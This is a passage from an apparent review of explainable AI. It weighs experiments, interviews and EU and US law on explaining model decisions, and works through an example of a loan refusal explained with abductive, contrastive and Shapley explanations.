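| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and Anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

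Risk of bias means weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as not making clear how they assigned people to groups. The studies at highest risk of bias reported the largest benefits. Without them, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The true benefit may well be even smaller than the average across all the studies.

Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation and concluded that type doesn't systematically affect performance. The intervals are too wide to establish that, since counterfactuals could be clearly harmful or clearly helpful and still fit the data. Haag also counted Anchors as counterfactuals because they show which changes would leave a prediction the same. This grouping is unfortunate for formal explanation because it combines sets of features that preserve a prediction with changes that overturn one.

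The meta-analysis also leaves out every study in which people had to predict what a model would do. Its results therefore concern whether explanations lead to better decisions, not whether they help people understand models. An explanation could, for example, help an applicant understand why a lender rejected her without leading to a better decision.

### What a test of the guarantee would need

None of these experiments varied completeness. All eight versions of the Shapley value satisfy it, at least before estimation errors. The bar charts also showed only the four largest scores, so participants couldn't have added up all of them. Lundberg and Lee's experiment with the $5 prize showed only that the Shapley division seemed natural to people. A direct test would be to show two groups the same chart, tell only one group that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and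 its average output, and see whether that group predicts the model's output better.

The guarantee in an abductive explanation is also untested in these experiments. The explanations of flowers and cacti do guarantee the classification, at least for the specimens in the study, but so did every version that Saribatur and colleagues compared. Nobody got an explanation without a guarantee, so the experiment can't show what the guarantee adds. (The word "abductive" is no help in looking for such tests. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment on stock trading in which it meant an explanation based on feature scores, which guarantees nothing.)

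Results on Anchors can't fill this gap. An Anchors rule with 95% precision resembles a probabilistic abductive explanation with a threshold of 0.95, but the program estimates the probability from a sample, so more than one in twenty of the matching applicants may be exceptions. Anchors also searches for rules that cover many cases, so a rule isn't necessarily minimal. If people do badly with Anchors, the cause could be the exceptions, the unnecessary conditions or the if-then format, and a guaranteed explanation would share only the format. If people do well, a guarantee might not improve their results.

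A fair test would give two groups explanations of the same length and format, guaranteed for one group and 95% precise for the other. The difference might still be hard to detect. Someone who applied the rule perfectly to new applicants who matched it would be right 100% of the time with the guarantee and 95% without it, so the guarantee could add at most about five points. With about 50 people per group, the experiment with the curves had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. If people varied as much as its designers assumed, detecting five points would take about three times as many people.

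A guarantee that a rule has no exceptions may do little to help people predict ordinary cases, but it matters when exceptions have to be ruled out. An auditor can't use a rule that holds 95% of the time to establish that a lender never rejects an applicant with a guarantor, however well people predict with that rule on average.

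## What interviews, practitioners and the law ask of an explanation

Experiments can show whether an explanation improves people's performance on a task, but the researchers choose the task. Researchers can learn what people want from an explanation by studying how people explain things to each other, interviewing them, or reading the laws that require companies to give reasons for their decisions.

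### How people explain things to each other

Many researchers in explainable AI have relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) instead surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main findings are that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

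People usually ask why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. In one of Miller's examples, a program has classified one picture as a fly and another as a beetle. The fly's five eyes help explain the difference, because the beetle has only two, but the fly's six legs don't, because the beetle also has six.

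The logical definition of a contrastive explanation fits this well when the model gives a yes-or-no answer, since there is only one foil. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) makes the same connection for counterfactual explanations. The definition fits less well when there are more classes, because it accepts a change to any other class. A patient who asks why a model diagnosed flu rather than pneumonia might learn only which symptoms would have led it to diagnose a cold.

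The foil can also be another person. An applicant might ask why the lender refused her but approved her sister. A feature attribution with the sister as the baseline answers that question, and any feature with the same value for both sisters scores zero. Being able to choose the baseline is a weakness for anyone who wants a single correct set of scores, but it is useful here as long as the applicant makes the choice, which she can't do if the lender computes everyone's scores against the same baseline.

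People also leave out most causes. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car accident that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, while an ordinary explanation cites one or two causes. Minimality also shortens explanations, but only by removing conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the outcome. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals were a better explanation than the oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch. But the explosion needed both, so a minimal set of conditions that guarantees it would include the oxygen, unless one adds the constraint that oxygen is always present.

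Other preferences, such as the preference for causes a person can control, are harder to capture. Girotto and co-authors told people about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious, and she later died. He was late partly because of a stop at a bar and partly because of delays he couldn't control. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar. A refused applicant may likewise prefer to hear about debts she can repay than about her age, but minimality doesn't distinguish between the two.

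Some of the experiments in Miller's review do support minimality. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant details about him made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people assumed the details mattered. The effect disappeared in a later experiment where people knew the details were chosen at random. A chart with dozens of tiny attribution scores might distract people in the same way.

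Kulesza and co-authors varied how correct and how complete their explanations of song recommendations were, where a complete explanation identified all the underlying causes. Completeness helped people understand the recommender more than correctness did, and people liked correct but incomplete explanations least. A single abductive explanation is often correct but incomplete, because it omits the other sets of features that would also have guaranteed the prediction.

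Miller argues that a statistical pattern rarely satisfies someone who wants a cause. A student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students got about 50%. This is a problem for explanations that only compare an applicant with a population, but also for explanations that don't use probabilities. Miller borrows the example of a bag that contains only red balls, which explains why someone drew a red ball but not why that ball is red. Similarly, an abductive explanation might state that the lender refuses everyone with high debt and no guarantor. This explains why it refused a particular applicant, but not why it has that rule.

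The standard definitions leave out the social side of explanation. In an experiment by Slugoski and co-authors, people read a police report about a schoolboy who had assaulted someone, and then explained the assault to a listener. They chose different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about the boy or about the circumstances of the fight. An abductive explanation, by contrast, is the same whether or not the applicant already knows that guarantors matter.

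A formal definition can take the listener into account. Miller describes one by Halpern and Pearl in which the listener considers several situations possible, and an explanation has to rule some out so that she can identify the cause. Günther and colleagues' test of whether an explanation is informative similarly starts from the set of models a user considers possible.

Miller's findings don't settle what a definition should require, however. Most of the experiments concern accidents, illnesses and human actions, and some of the habits they reveal are biases. Lombrozo, for example, found that people often preferred a single cause for a patient's symptoms even when they had information showing that a combination was more likely. A lender that imitated this habit might give applicants simple reasons that were wrong.

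### What clinicians and data scientists say

For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each. The clinicians' fields included general practice, oncology, radiology and surgery. The interviewer used one toy example to show them a bar chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation and a model made of short, weighted rules.

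The clinicians tended to prefer the scores, which they found intuitive and could take in at a glance. But this simplicity made some suspicious. One asked whether it was "really then that simple", and another found the scores almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Two of the ten who discussed the methods said they already knew this type of chart and might be biased towards it.

Counterfactuals took longer to understand but gave more insight into the effect of a change. One objection was that changing a feature alters the model's prediction but may not alter the patient's health. Another was that a counterfactual describes a different patient, and there is no clear reason to look at that one out of endless others. The logical definitions do not settle this second objection, because they leave open how to choose among many correct explanations.

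Rules resembled the clinicians' own reasoning and gave them something concrete to base an important decision on. Two of the ten clinicians thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. These rules were the model itself, so the comments don't show what clinicians would think of an abductive explanation of some other model.

About half of the clinicians also said, without being asked, that they wanted to know what data the developers had used, how they had validated the model, how large the sample was and how certain each prediction was. None of the three methods provides this information. Röber and colleagues report that pathologists made similar requests in earlier interviews, for example to know how cautious a tool was in its decisions. The formal definitions can't meet most of these requests because they include the model's function but nothing about how it was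 developed or validated.

One clinician distinguished trusting a device from taking responsibility for a decision, and wondered how doctors could be comfortable taking responsibility for a conclusion they hadn't reached themselves. A proof that the explanation is correct wouldn't remove this worry, since it only shows that the model would make the same prediction for patients who match the explanation. Three of eight clinicians said trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, as it does for laboratory equipment whose workings they don't know.

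This is a small study of people who agreed to talk about explainable AI, and they reacted to an example rather than using a tool at work. Their preference for SHAP scores is also weak evidence that the scores help, because people are poor judges of how well they understand an explanation. Röber and colleagues worry that a simple chart gives a false sense of understanding, especially when it agrees with what a clinician already believes.

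In 2020, Kaur and co-authors found that data scientists who used explanation tools, including SHAP, trusted the tools too much and often misread the charts. In 2022, Krishna and co-authors interviewed data scientists and found that many relied on improvised rules of thumb when explanation methods disagreed. Axioms don't necessarily settle such disagreements, because each method can satisfy its own axioms. A practitioner has to know which question she is asking before she can tell which axioms are relevant.

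### A right to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people do have this right.

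The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that she couldn't tell from this how the agency had arrived at her score.

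An expert for another Austrian court then proposed that the agency disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice held instead that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A model can therefore be transparent in Lipton's sense, because someone could carry out every calculation, and still not satisfy the law. Few real credit models are short enough to state in a sentence, as the loan rule is.

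The Court of Justice said that the Austrian court could, for example, find it sufficient for the customer to be told to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations both provide this information. SHAP scores are much less suitable, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can't reliably infer the effect of a change from them. But the Court offered this only as a possibility, so its ruling doesn't mean that EU law requires counterfactuals.

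The judgment also requires more than any of the formal definitions provide. A customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. An abductive explanation can omit some of these data. For the rejected applicant with a high income, it omits her income, which the lender considered although it was irrelevant to the result. The information must also be easily accessible and in plain language. Its purpose is to let the customer express her view and contest the decision.

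The explanation must also describe the procedure that the company actually applied. The agency's account didn't match the result it had sent to the phone company, and the Court held that the agency must explain how it had reached that result. An explanation can be complete or subset-minimal and still fail this requirement because it describes the wrong model.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A formal guarantee could be useful here, because an authority with access to the model could check that an abductive explanation was correct without showing the model to the customer.

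Article 13 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover a system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its training data, which is close to what the clinicians wanted. An attribution might help deployers interpret the output, but it doesn't contain this information.

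Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The relevant features, or those with the largest scores, could reasonably count as the main elements, but they don't necessarily explain the system's role. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the article also covers decisions in which a person takes part. If a loan officer can overrule the model, an explanation of the model's output doesn't show how much that output influenced her.

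These duties probably don't help most applicants yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed Article 13. In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Article 13 applies to one group of systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes credit assessment.

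The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it should apply from the Act's general starting date, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives as 2 August 2026. However, the amended Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before the main rules for them apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender's present system therefore seems to be outside Article 86 too, and the GDPR remains the more useful law for someone the lender refuses today.

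### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law imposes a more specific duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender can't just state that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually choose from standard phrases, for example that card balances are too high compared with credit limits.

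The official interpretation of the rule discourages giving more than four reasons, and the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. A lender therefore can't base a reason on a conditional SHAP score for a feature the model never uses. The interpretation doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The regulation also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points were furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. For a system that adds up points, these differences are marginal Shapley values with one of those two groups as the baseline. The regulation therefore accepts feature attribution but leaves the choice of baseline to the lender.

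An abductive explanation would be specific, but it doesn't rank its features, so it wouldn't identify the principal reasons. Attributions do rank features, but no axiom determines how large a score must be to count as "principal". Rankings can also change when a lender retrains its model, so two applicants with the same record might receive different reasons a month apart.

### An applicant with nothing in her favour

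Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has a low income, high debt and no guarantor. Her sister, who has a high income, low debt and no guarantor, got a loan. So did a friend with a low income, high debt and a guarantor. The table shows explanations of the refusal under several of the formal definitions.

| Kind of explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Abductive | {low income, no guarantor} and {high debt, no guarantor} |
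| Contrastive | {guarantor} and {income, debt} |
| SHAP scores with fair coins | income −1/12, debt −1/12, guarantor −11/24 |
| Shapley values, sister as baseline | income −1/2, debt −1/2, guarantor 0 |
| Shapley values, friend as baseline | income 0, debt 0, guarantor −1 |

If the lender gives her only the second abductive explanation, she may pay off her debt and apply again. The lender will refuse her again, because a low income and no guarantor are also enough for a refusal. The SHAP scores could mislead her in a similar way, because her income has a negative score but a higher income alone wouldn't get her the loan.

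Comparing the applicant with two people she knows gives opposite reasons, and both are right. The same problem affects an American lender that compares her with applicants who only just passed. If that group contains only people like her sister and her friend, the missing guarantor is the main reason unless more than two thirds of them resemble her sister, in which case income and debt tie for first place. Her record and the lender's rule are the same in both cases.

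The lender could avoid the problem by listing all three factors, which is within the recommended limit of four. That would probably satisfy Regulation B, but the applicant couldn't tell from the list that a guarantor would be enough, or that without one she would need to change both her income and her debt.

According to the two contrastive explanations, she would have got the loan with a guarantor, or with a high income and low debt. These explanations are short and easy to understand, and they show how different data would have changed the result, as in the Court of Justice's example. A model with many features can have far too many contrastive explanations to list, so a lender would have to select a few. The best selection depends on facts about the applicant, such as whether she knows anyone who would act as a guarantor, and the definitions don't include such facts.

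She might also want to contest the decision. If the lender's record of her debt is wrong, the contrastive explanations show that correcting it wouldn't be enough to get her the loan. But if she thinks it's unfair to refuse people because they have no guarantor, none of the explanations in the table would help her argue that. She would need evidence about how often such people repay their loans, and the lender's reasons for adopting the rule.
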